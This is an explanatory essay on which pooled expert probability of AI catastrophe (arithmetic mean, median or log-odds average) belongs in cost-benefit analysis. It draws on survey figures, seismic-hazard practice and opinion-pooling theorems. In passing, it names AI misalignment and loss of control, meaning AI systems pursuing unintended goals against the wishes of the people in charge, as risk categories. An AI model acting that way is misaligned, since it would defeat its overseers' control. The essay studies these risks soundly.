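# Which pooled AI risk probability belongs in expected-value and cost-benefit analysis

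## Expected loss, expert probabilities and the ways of averaging them

Cost-benefit analysis evaluates a policy by converting its costs and effects into a single unit, usually money, and comparing the totals. When the policy guards against something that may never happen, the comparison also needs a probability. A sea wall may be worth its cost on a coast that floods every ten years but not on one that floods every ten thousand.

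Economists now apply the method to catastrophes that advanced artificial intelligence might cause, such as human extinction or the death of a large share of humanity. They ask how much a government should spend on preventing them, or whether slower development would be worth the lost growth. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so analysts can't estimate the probability from past cases. They have to rely on experts, and some experts' estimates differ by factors of hundreds. An analyst who wants one number must pool these estimates, and common ways of pooling can give results almost ten times apart. Statisticians, forecasters and philosophers disagree about which result should be used in the calculation.

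### From a probability to a verdict

A *catastrophe probability* is the probability that an expert gives to a stated AI catastrophe happening by a stated date. "A 5% chance of doom" has no definite meaning without a definition of doom and a date. The *expected loss* is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the loss if it happens. If the probability is 2% and the loss would be $100 trillion, the expected loss is $2 trillion.

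Few policies would remove the whole risk. What a policy's benefit depends on is its *risk reduction*, the fall in catastrophe probability that it causes. Write p for the probability without the policy, r for the share of the risk that the policy removes, L for the loss and C for the cost. Then:

risk reduction = r × p

net benefit = r × p × L − C

A policy passes if its net benefit is positive. Setting the net benefit to zero and solving for p gives the *break-even probability*, the catastrophe probability at which the expected benefit equals the cost:

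break-even probability = C / (r × L)

A programme that costs 0.1% of the value at stake and removes a tenth of the risk breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%. A person should therefore want the programme if and only if they put the probability above 1%. This assumes that the programme removes a tenth of the risk however large the risk is.

### Three averages of the same four experts

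Suppose four experts give probabilities of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% for the same event by the same date. Each estimate is ten times the one before it. Estimates from real panels are less evenly spaced, but they can vary this widely.

The *arithmetic mean* is the sum of the probabilities divided by their number:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

For the panel, that is 11.11% / 4, or 2.78%. The most worried expert contributes 2.5 of those 2.78 percentage points. An analyst who trusts some experts more than others can multiply each probability by a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and sum the results. This gives a weighted arithmetic mean, which statisticians also call a linear pool.

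The *median* is the middle value when the estimates are sorted, or the point halfway between the middle two if there is an even number of estimates. Here it is 0.55%, halfway between 0.1% and 1%. It does not depend on how extreme the outer estimates are, so if the expert at 10% moved to 90%, the median would not change.

The third average works with odds. The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p / (1 − p), so that 10% becomes 1 to 9 and 0.01% becomes 1 to 9,999. To get the *log-odds average*, take the logarithm of each expert's odds, average the logarithms, and turn the answer back into a probability. The panel's natural logarithms are −9.21, −6.91, −4.60 and −2.20. Their average is −5.73, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 307 and a probability of 0.32%. Multiplying the odds together and taking the nth root comes to the same thing,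 which is why many writers speak of the geometric mean of odds:

G = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

log-odds average = G / (1 + G)

A small probability nearly equals its odds, so averaging the logarithms of the probabilities also gives 0.32% for the panel. The term *log-space pooling* covers both rules.

The arithmetic mean responds to differences between estimates, while the log-odds average responds to ratios. If the most sceptical expert drops from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the arithmetic mean falls only from 2.778% to 2.775%, but the log-odds average falls by two thirds, to 0.10%. If instead the most worried expert goes from 10% to 20%, the arithmetic mean nearly doubles, to 5.28%, and the log-odds average rises only to 0.40%. The log-odds average also has a practical problem: zero has no logarithm, so a single answer of 0% makes the average zero, however worried the other experts are. If one expert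 answers 0% and another 100%, the average is undefined.

With $100 trillion at stake, the programme described above costs $100 billion. Its fate depends on the average:

| Pooling rule | Pooled probability | Expected benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 2.78% | $278 billion | +$178 billion |
| Median | 0.55% | $55 billion | −$45 billion |
| Log-odds average | 0.32% | $32 billion | −$68 billion |

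The case for the arithmetic mean starts from the fact that expected loss rises in proportion to probability, while the case for averaging log odds rests on how experts' evidence combines and on forecasting records. The choice between them would matter little in practice if experts gave similar probabilities.

### How far apart real estimates lie

Expert probabilities of AI catastrophe vary widely. The newest forecasts of a very large catastrophe are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It contains answers given between 19 May and 10 June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) and members of the public. One event the panel considered was an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, with AI no more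 than a capable assistant, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030 and 1% by 2050. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1% and 5%. An analyst who wants one unconditional probability must therefore estimate how likely each scenario is. The definition of the event matters even more. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050.

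In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for catastrophe between those two, at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, by 2030. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, a survey with several rounds in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. Each expert estimated probabilities only for risks within their expertise. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5% if practices stay as they are. This figure is not comparable with an extinction estimate, because a financial loss of more than $100 billion would be enough to count as a catastrophe.

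The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives medians but no means, while Saeri and colleagues give means for these probabilities. For both averages, one has to go back to autumn 2023, when Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals. They asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and set no deadline. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found that the middle 90% of these answers ran from 0% to 70%. A policy that breaks even at a probability of 10% would pass a cost-benefit test using the mean but fail one using the median. The most extreme answers were 0% and 100%, so the log-odds average is undefined unless the analyst replaces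 both with less extreme numbers, and the result then depends on the numbers chosen.

Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their answers probably reflect published surveys and so can't replace expert judgement, but they are useful for comparison. The middle 90% lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, and the mean (10.2%) and median (10.0%) were almost equal. The choice between mean and median matters for the human answers because they are so spread out, with a long tail of high estimates.

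| Survey | Event and date | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | AI experts | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid progress) | – |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities, by 2030 | Experts on this risk, from a panel of 272 | – | 21.5% |
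| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI, no date | 1,321 AI authors | 5% | 16.2% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming human-level AI arrives | 2,704 AI authors | 5% | 9% |

The last two rows have the same median but different means. Respondents to the "extremely bad" question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, and their mean was little more than half that of the direct question. The mean for that outcome also fell from 14% in the 2022 survey to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. A cost-benefit analysis that uses the arithmetic mean is therefore sensitive to how the question is worded and who happens to reply.

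The second of these worries is hard to dismiss. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends its sample in its *FAQ*. About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted took part, the invitation did not mention risk, and the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is decent evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the median, but much weaker evidence about the mean. If a tenth of the respondents gave estimates averaging 60%, they would account for 6 of the mean's 16.2 percentage points. Without them, the mean would drop to about 11%, while the median might hardly change.

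Earlier exercises had shown that estimates differ between groups as well as between individuals. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, forecasters and specialists exchanged arguments and estimated the probability that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report medians of 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters and 3% for the AI experts, about an eightfold difference.

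A follow-up study brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives 0.1% for the sceptical group and 25% for the concerned group, a ratio of 250. The project's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, gives 0.12% and 20% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, a ratio of about 170. If the two groups in that summary are treated as two experts of equal weight, the arithmetic mean is 10.1% and the log-odds average is 1.7%. The programme with the 1% break-even probability now passes on both averages, while one with a break-even probability of 5% passes only on the arithmetic mean. The choice of average changes the verdict only when the break-even probability falls between the averages, but that interval is wide when estimates are this dispersed.

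### Surveyed risk and risk without mitigation

Individual survey answers about extinction also normally assume that companies will do some safety work and governments will step in at some point, because respondents are describing the future they expect. Some respondents to the 2026 panel said that warning events would trigger protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert on that panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

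Many economic models use a different probability from the one experts give in surveys. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) cites the 2023 survey as a reason to take the danger seriously, but its model starts with the extinction risk "with zero mitigation effort", 1% in the baseline, and spending then reduces it. If safety work does any good, an expert's estimate of that starting risk should be higher than their survey answer. An analyst who uses the survey answer as the input counts the expected safety work twice, once in the estimate and once as the effect of the spending.

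Saeri and colleagues come closest to measuring this gap, because their experts judged every risk under two scenarios. Organisations and governments carry on as now in the first, adding no new AI-specific measures, and make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" in the second. Between the first scenario and the second, the mean probability of catastrophe fell from 21.5% to 12% for dangerous capabilities, from about 17% to 9% for AI misalignment (systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), and from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states). The experts therefore thought that moderate effort would remove roughly half of each risk. Doubling every survey answer on this basis would be rash, because the threshold for catastrophe was low, the description of the efforts was so brief that each expert may have pictured a different package, and the first scenario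 already includes present safety work, so the drop from a world with no mitigation at all would be larger still.

Other recent figures point the same way but don't settle the size. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that reused the 2023 question with the word "unimpeded" added. The audience's mean before the event was 50.5%. But people who choose to attend an evening on AI and extinction are not a representative sample of AI researchers, and the effect of the added word can't be separated from the effect of who attended. Individual estimates also come with conditions. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put human extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and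 Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date attached. Because these estimates are for different events, their average would not be the probability of either one.

Which probability an analyst needs depends on the policy. For one extra programme, p is the risk if everything else goes ahead without it. The analyst can use a survey answer for this, as long as the respondents were not already counting on that programme. For a society's whole safety budget, p is the risk with no budget. No single multiplier converts the first risk into the second, because experts can reach the same answer for different reasons. One may say 1% because AI looks harmless. Another may say 1% while believing that the risk would be 50% if developers and governments were not going to work hard to reduce it. Surveys and averages treat these two answers alike, but the second expert should value the safety budget far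 more than the first.

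## The argument that expected loss calls for the arithmetic mean

Supporters of the arithmetic mean often put their case in one sentence: expected loss is proportional to probability, so analysts should average probabilities. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A decision-maker should choose the act with the highest expected value.
2. Expected loss is linear in probability, so doubling the probability of a catastrophe doubles its expected loss.
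3. Each expert's estimate is a rival hypothesis about the probability. The decision-maker gives each hypothesis a weight, and the weights add up to one.
4. By the law of total probability, the decision-maker's own probability is the sum of the experts' probabilities, each multiplied by its weight.

If pᵢ is expert i's probability and wᵢ the weight on that expert, then:

credence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

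*Credence* here means the decision-maker's own probability after considering the experts' reports. With equal weights, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. The one-sentence version leaves out the step about rival hypotheses, which the conclusion depends on.

### What follows from expected value alone

Suppose an official reads the estimates of the four-expert panel (0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%), decides that the log-odds average is the best summary of the evidence, and adopts 0.32% as their credence. They calculate that the $100 billion programme has an expected benefit of $32 billion and reject it. This official maximises expected value and treats expected loss as linear in probability. If they have made a mistake, it is in how they reached 0.32%. Expected-value reasoning involves multiplying the loss by a credence, but it doesn't specify how to get that credence from four reports.

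Because the net benefit is linear in probability, averaging the experts' probabilities before calculating it gives the same result as calculating it for each expert and then averaging. If the most sceptical expert is right, the programme loses $99 billion on balance. If one of the other three is right, it loses $90 billion, breaks even or gains $900 billion, respectively. The average of the four results is a gain of $178 billion, the same as the net benefit at the arithmetic mean of 2.78%. The two calculations would give different results if the benefit were not proportional to probability, as with the expected lifespan of an institution that might fail in any year. But either calculation matters only to someone who already has a reason to treat the four experts' verdicts as four possibilities and to weight them.

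Some people reject the rule of maximising expected value, for instance because they are averse to ambiguity, meaning that they prefer options with known probabilities. The rule also requires a measure, L, of how bad the loss is, which need not be in dollars. Losing everything may be far more than twice as bad as losing half. That affects L, but the expected loss is still p × L, which is linear in p.

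### Treating the experts as rival hypotheses

A *mixture* is a credence formed by taking a weighted average of the probabilities that rival hypotheses give. For example, four sealed envelopes might contain the probabilities 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. One is the estimate of an analyst who has considered everything known about the subject, a prankster made up the other three, and there is no way to tell which is which. Each number then has a 25% chance of being the right probability, and the only credence consistent with this is their arithmetic mean, 2.78%.

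Alex Mennen's essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes the conditions more exactly: one expert is well calibrated (about a tenth of the events they call 10% likely happen) and uses all the available information, the other experts add nothing useful, and the reader cannot tell which expert is the good one, even after seeing all their estimates.

A commenter on the essay built a simulation in which that last condition fails. A probability starts at 50% and moves up and down as evidence comes in, and each expert reports its value at a random moment. The expert who looked last is the best informed. Nobody knows who that was, but more extreme values tend to come from later looks and so deserve more weight. Averaging log odds did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and Mennen accepted that it did so for good reasons. The argument for averaging probabilities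 therefore requires that one expert is right, that nobody knows which, and that the estimates themselves give no clue.

The mixture also fails when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. In Mennen's example, everyone starts at 50%, and two experts then collect independent evidence that brings each of them down to 25%. Each expert's evidence is 3 to 1 against the event, so the combined evidence is 9 to 1 against and the right credence is 10%. If everyone had instead started at 10% and both experts had moved up to 25%, the right credence would be 50%. Any average of 25% and 25% is 25%, so an analyst who treats the reports as evidence may have to choose a probability outside the experts' range.

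AI experts fit the model best when they reason from incompatible assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's separate figures for slow and rapid AI progress come close to this. Only one of those scenarios can happen, so an analyst should multiply each figure by the probability of its scenario and add the results. Averaging the log odds would clearly be wrong there.

Most survey answers fit this argument less neatly, because they already average over each expert's own uncertainty. Suppose catastrophe has a probability of 20% if advanced AI is hard to control and 0.01% if it is easy. An expert who gives a 5% chance to "hard" will report about 1%, and one who gives it a 50% chance will report about 10%. Each report is a mixture of the same two hypotheses with different weights, rather than a separate hypothesis about how the world works. Taking the arithmetic mean of the reports, 5.5%,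 is equivalent to averaging the experts' weights on "hard" to 27.5%. That may be reasonable, but it assumes that arithmetic averaging is the right way to combine their opinions about "hard", which is the question at issue. A theorem by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew supports the weighted arithmetic mean in a different way, based on what all the experts agree on.

### Why a one-off choice needs only the mean

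Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, explained why a single decision requires only one probability, even when the possible probabilities are widely spread. He uses the term "definitive number" for the value you would adopt as your probability if you knew it. Since you don't know it, you have a distribution over its possible values. Consistency then requires your probability for a single occurrence to be the mean of that distribution, not the median. The same applies to any decision you have to make without further information.

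An example with urns shows why. In one set-up, a coin toss decides whether you draw from an urn with 1% dangerous balls or one with 19%. In another, you have a 90% chance of getting an urn with 0.1% dangerous balls and a 10% chance of getting one with 99.1%. The second set-up has a far wider spread, but if you must draw one ball without looking inside, your risk is 10% in both.

A bet with two coins shows how using an average other than the arithmetic mean can cost money. The player wins $80 if both coins land heads and loses $20 otherwise. Coin A is fair. Coin B lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, and the bet breaks even at 20%.

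The arithmetic mean is 25%, which makes the bet worth 0.25 × $80 − 0.75 × $20, or $5. If a thousand people each played once with a freshly chosen coin B, about 250 would win, and the group would gain about $5,000. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.0985, which corresponds to a probability of 9.0%. At that probability the bet loses $11 on average, so a player who used the geometric mean would turn down a good bet.

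The log-odds average also depends on how the bet is described. Before anyone knows its bias, coin B has a 50% chance of landing heads. If a player describes it that way, the chance of winning the same bet is 25% rather than 9.0%, because there are no longer two probabilities to average. A player who knows that coin B is one of two kinds should therefore use 25%. But the bet doesn't show whether two experts who say 1% and 49% resemble the two kinds of coin.

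The spread matters again when events can repeat. Howard's example was the failure of nuclear power plants. Suppose the four-expert panel were estimating the annual chance that a reactor of a new design fails, and that exactly one of them, with equal probability, is right. The chance for any one reactor is 2.78%. If one fails, the expert who said 10% becomes much more likely to be right, and the probability for a second reactor of the same design rises to 9.1%. Human extinction can't repeat, but smaller AI accidents can, and each would give observers some evidence about who had the better estimate.

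The spread also matters to people who can investigate before they choose. A player who could find out which kind of coin B was would bet only if the chance of winning was 49%. That raises the value of the game from $5 to $14.50, so the information is worth up to $9.50. If the player can't investigate, describing the spread doesn't change the choice. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* argues on these grounds that quantifying uncertainty about probabilities, as official guidance urges risk analysts to do, often has no value as information.

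### Extreme estimates and the weights behind them

The averages come apart most dramatically when one estimate is tiny. An example from the online debate over pooling offers a choice between a sure prize worth 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The gamble is the better choice if p is above 2%. One expert says that p is 10%, and the second expert's estimate varies:

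| Second expert | Arithmetic mean | Value of gamble | Log-odds average | Value of gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5.05% | 25.25 | 1.04% | 5.2 |
| 0.0000001% | 5.00% | 25.00 | 0.001% | 0.005 |
| 0% | 5.00% | 25.00 | 0% | 0 |

The arithmetic mean makes the gamble worth taking in every row, while the log-odds average makes it worth taking in none. With the log-odds average, a prize a thousand times larger would still leave the gamble in the middle row worth only about 5, and no prize would be large enough in the last row. It seems wrong to ignore a prize of 500,000 that one of two experts gives a 10% chance merely because the other is extremely confident that it won't be won.

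That reaction assumes that the first expert has a serious chance of being right. A commenter on Mennen's essay gave an example where that assumption fails. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has one chance in 100 million of winning, and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket an excellent investment. Another commenter gave an example with the same numbers in which the tenth person should be taken seriously. The question is whether you will be infected within a year by a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine people go by the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up in a database, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten.

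A mixture can handle both cases only if the weights change between them. The tenth person must get almost no weight in the lottery case and nearly all the weight in the virus case. Using equal weights therefore makes an assumption about the experts that the law of total probability doesn't support.

Mennen also objects to the idea that a very small probability must reflect very strong evidence. In Mennen's example, two experts predict the next 20 tosses of a coin. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. The second expert's probability is less extreme, but it would take much stronger evidence to justify. The example is a good reason not to give extreme probabilities extra weight in general, but it doesn't show that a particular AI expert who says 0.01% lacks good evidence.

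The essay also objects that probabilities pooled by averaging log odds may not add up to 100%. For example, three experts might consider three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, with each expert giving 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. Averaging log odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%, while averaging probabilities gives every outcome a third. One commenter suggested scaling the results up until they total 100%. Mennen answered that the probability of the first outcome would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about the other two. This matters for cost-benefit analysis because an analyst who pools the probability of each separate route to a catastrophe and adds the results can get a different expected loss from one who pools the total probability.

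Mennen calls probabilities "the correct scale to use for decision-making", because a fall from 0.01% to 0.0000001% barely changes an expected loss, while a rise from 1% to 3% triples it. A commenter went further and proposed averaging probabilities for bets but log odds for forecasts. The reply was that good scoring rules for forecasts reward people for stating the probability they would bet on. That seems right, and it also weakens Mennen's argument about scale. If a person has one credence for an event, in bets and forecasts alike, its use in a decision can't determine how they should form it.

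### The precedent in earthquake engineering

Earthquake engineers have long argued about whether to use the mean. To design a nuclear plant, they need to know how often the ground at the site will shake harder than a given level. A hazard curve gives the annual frequency for every level of shaking. Specialists disagree about faults, maximum magnitudes and how shaking fades with distance, so more than one curve is defensible.

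Bommer (2022), in *Earthquake hazard and risk analysis for natural and induced seismicity*, explains the usual solution, a logic tree. Each disputed point is a node, and each defensible answer is a branch with a weight. The weights at each node add up to one. Each path through the tree produces a curve, weighted by the product of the weights along the path, so four nodes with two branches each give 16 curves. To get the mean hazard, analysts take the weighted average of the curves' annual frequencies at each level of shaking. This is the weighted arithmetic mean of the mixture argument, and Bommer reports that the mean curve is the output practitioners use most. Some regulators use a different output. For example, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the 84th percentile for nuclear sites.

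McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, argued that a decision-maker who needs a single representation of the hazard should always prefer the mean. They cited modern interpretations of probability and precedents in safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. A US National Research Council panel had given another reason in *Treatment of Uncertainty* (1997). Analysts can model earthquakes in the eastern United States as striking at random across a region, or as coming from particular faults whose number and position are unknown. Both models give about the same mean because the total ignorance is the same, but the model with unknown faults produces a much wider range of hazard curves, and so a different median. A decision based on the median therefore depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model, much as the log-odds average for the two coins depended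 on how the player described coin B.

In 2005, Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued against relying on the mean. *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies* (Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues, 2014) summarises their point that the mean hazard curve is highly sensitive to the most severe alternatives in the logic tree. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, the highest of 2,750 curves contributed 13% of the mean. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, a set of maps for the 2023 US hazard model, also warns that outlier branches can dominate the average.

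Douglas and colleagues found that means and medians were generally similar in a Europe-wide project but far apart in the most elaborate studies, such as those for Swiss nuclear plants and the proposed waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The elaborate studies often include more extreme alternatives, so a wider search for expert opinion on AI could also pull the mean further from the median.

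The arithmetic mean is sensitive to extreme branches because expected loss is, so this sensitivity is not a flaw in the mean. A severe branch with a 1% chance of being right should get 1% of the weight, however much of the expected loss it then accounts for. The objection does show that analysts should examine the weights on severe branches very carefully. In the four-expert panel, cutting the most worried expert's weight from 25% to 5% and dividing the remaining weight equally among the others lowers the pooled probability from 2.78% to 0.85%. The programme that breaks even at 1% then fails the cost-benefit test, even though the pooled probability is still a weighted arithmetic mean.

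Seismologists disagree about what the weights mean. Zanetti, Chiffi and Petrini (2023), in *Epistemic and Non-epistemic Values in Earthquake Engineering*, describe a branch's weight as the probability that the choice is correct, given everything earlier in the tree. Critics object that this definition requires the branches to exclude one another and cover every possibility, which real models don't do. MacGillivray (2020), in *Handling Uncertainty in Models of Seismic and Postseismic Hazards*, reports that many analysts now read the weight as the probability that a model is the best one available.

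The newer reading is more realistic, but it fits the law of total probability less closely. The best of four poor experts may still be wrong, so learning who was best would not oblige anyone to adopt that expert's number. An analyst can fix this by adding a hypothesis that none of the experts is right, with its own weight and a probability that the analyst has to supply.

The National Research Council panel added an exception for cases where new research may change the mean during the life of a project. It said the decision should allow for such a change, because strengthening a finished plant is very expensive, while learning that it was safer than necessary saves little. Similarly, a government that regulates AI in stages still maximises expected value, but it has to consider what it may learn later as well as its credence today.

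In seismic studies, paid panels of specialists also judge how credible each model is before the results are averaged. Published means from AI surveys usually weight every respondent equally. The adversarial collaboration between AI sceptics and worried forecasters, whose estimates were 0.12% and 20%, shows how much such judgements could matter. A programme that breaks even at a 1% risk passes a cost-benefit test if the worried group gets more than about 4.4% of the weight. For a programme that breaks even at 5%, the group needs about 25%.

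## Respecting what all the experts agree on

The mixture argument works only if the decision-maker can treat the experts' estimates as rival hypotheses. Another argument for averaging probabilities doesn't need that assumption. It starts from the condition that if every expert expects one policy to do better than another, a decision-maker who relies on those experts should expect the same. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto condition, "ex ante" because it concerns what people prefer before they know how things will turn out.

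Philippe Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the example of an insurer who consults a panel of experts about a new kind of policy. The insurer doesn't know how to get probabilities from the experts, so the experts can only say which version of the policy they prefer. If they all prefer the same version, it would be odd for the insurer to sell a different one. Among rules that produce a single set of probabilities, only weighted arithmetic means always respect unanimous preferences like this.

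### Two experts who agree on the total

Suppose two experts, Ana and Ben, both give a 10% probability to an AI catastrophe that does $100 trillion of damage by 2100. They disagree about how it would happen. Ana puts 9% on misuse (people using AI to do deliberate harm) and 1% on loss of control (AI systems acting against the wishes of the people in charge of them). Ben puts 1% on misuse and 9% on loss of control. A government is considering an $800 billion programme that would cut both risks by a tenth. The programme breaks even at a total risk of 8%, so both experts favour it.

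An analyst can pool their views in log space by taking the geometric mean of the two probabilities for each of the three outcomes. For misuse, that is the square root of 9% × 1%, or 3%. Loss of control also gets 3%, and no catastrophe gets 90%. These add up to only 96%. As Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Geometric Pooling*, geometric means of probabilities generally need rescaling to total 100%, and the analyst has to choose which list of outcomes to rescale over. Rescaling over these three outcomes means dividing each figure by 0.96.

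| | Misuse | Loss of control | Total risk | Net benefit of programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9% | 1% | 10% | +$200 billion |
| Ben | 1% | 9% | 10% | +$200 billion |
| Arithmetic mean | 5% | 5% | 10% | +$200 billion |
| Log-space pooling, rescaled | 3.125% | 3.125% | 6.25% | −$175 billion |

Log-space pooling makes the government reject a programme that both its advisers want, because the rule gives more weight to whoever is less worried about each route. A weighted arithmetic mean would give 3.125% for misuse if Ana had 27% of the weight and Ben 73%. It would need the opposite weights to give 3.125% for loss of control, so no single pair of weights produces both results.

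### Why only weighted arithmetic means pass

A weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities can't reverse a policy ranking that all the experts share. A policy's expected value under the pooled probability is the same weighted mean of its expected values under each expert's probability. If every expert expects policy A to beat policy B, the pooled advantage of A is an average of positive numbers, so it is positive too.

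Only a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities is guaranteed to preserve their agreement about which option is better. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, derive this from a theorem in Mongin's *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995). If a pooling rule gives some panel probabilities that are not such a mean, there are two options such that every expert on the panel expects more from one, while the pooled probabilities favour the other. The result assumes that the experts value outcomes alike, so it doesn't cover cases where they agree on an option only because their differences in beliefs and values offset each other.

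The proof is easiest to see on a graph, with the probability of misuse on the horizontal axis and the probability of loss of control on the vertical axis. Ana is at (9, 1) and Ben is at (1, 9). Their weighted arithmetic means are the points on the straight line between them. The log-space result, (3.125, 3.125), lies below that line, nearer the origin. A second line, through all the points where the two risks add up to 8%, separates people who should want the government's programme, above it, from those who should not, below it. Ana, Ben and all their weighted means are above this second line, but the log-space result is below it.

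With three experts who disagree, the weighted means of their probabilities usually fill a triangle with an expert at each corner. With more experts they fill a polygon, and with more outcomes a many-sided solid. These shapes have no dents or holes, so a straight line or flat plane can always separate the shape from any point outside it. Elkin and Pettigrew turn that plane into a choice between two options. One pays a different amount in each outcome, set by the plane's tilt. The other pays the same sum in every outcome, which depends on the plane's position. The experts are all on one side of the plane and prefer one option, while the pooled probabilities are on the other side and give the other option a higher expected value. If the pooled point is inside the shape, no plane can separate it from all the corners.

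Richard Pettigrew gave a betting version of the argument in 2018, in *A Dutch Book argument for linear pooling*. Someone who gives an event a probability of 6.25% should regard $6.25 as a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Pettigrew showed that if pooled probabilities are not a weighted arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities, then someone who uses them will regard some set of bets as fair even though every expert expects those bets to lose money. For example, an official who uses the log-space result would sell a ticket on "catastrophe by either route" for $6.25. Ana and Ben both think the ticket is worth $10, so they expect the official to lose $3.75. A "Dutch book" usually means a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Here the official still makes a profit if there is no catastrophe, and the argument has force only if the experts' expectations deserve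 respect.

A similar result holds for accuracy instead of money. Pettigrew (2016), in *On the accuracy of group credences*, showed it for a family of accuracy measures that includes squared error. If a group's probabilities are not a weighted arithmetic mean of its members', there is a weighted mean that every member expects to be more accurate. For instance, Ana and Ben both expect the arithmetic mean to have a smaller squared error than the log-space result.

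### Averages that don't add up

An analyst could skip the rescaling and average the log odds of each event separately. For Ana and Ben, this gives about 3.1% for each route and 6.1% for the two together. But applying the same rule directly to their probabilities of a catastrophe by either route gives 10%.

Such inconsistency can lose money. In Mennen's example from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, the log-odds averages for three outcomes, one of which must happen, add up to only about 97%. An official who sells a ticket paying $100 on each outcome at those odds collects $97.40 and has to pay out $100 whichever outcome occurs. Rescaling the averages to total 100% would prevent this loss, but rescaling didn't stop log-space pooling from contradicting what Ana and Ben agreed on.

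A supporter of log odds might instead pool the total risk first and then divide it between the routes. This works for Ana and Ben as long as they agree on the total. If both put it at 10%, averaging the log odds of their 9-to-1 and 1-to-9 splits gives 5% for each route. Now suppose Ben lowers his total to 1% but still attributes nine tenths of it to loss of control. The log-odds average of the two totals is 3.24%, and an even split puts 1.62% on loss of control. This exceeds both experts' own figures, 1% for Ana and 0.9% for Ben. If a programme against loss of control alone breaks even at 1.3%, the pooled figure justifies it even though both experts oppose it.

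### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem requires the experts' probabilities to be weighted but doesn't determine the weights. Equal weights satisfy it, and so does giving one expert all the weight. Mongin treated aggregation as a "single-profile exercise", meaning that the theorem concerns one fixed set of opinions. The weights can therefore change when the opinions do, for example after new evidence. Pettigrew admits to having little to say about how to set the weights.

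For a single yes-or-no event, the theorem allows any number between the lowest and highest estimates, because each is a weighted arithmetic mean for some choice of weights. In the four-expert panel, that range runs from 0.01% to 10%, so under the theorem the median of 0.55% and the log-odds average of 0.32% are as acceptable as the equal-weight mean of 2.78%. Many cost-benefit models of AI use just one catastrophe probability, so the theorem gives no reason to avoid the log-odds average in them. It constrains the choice only when several outcomes matter separately.

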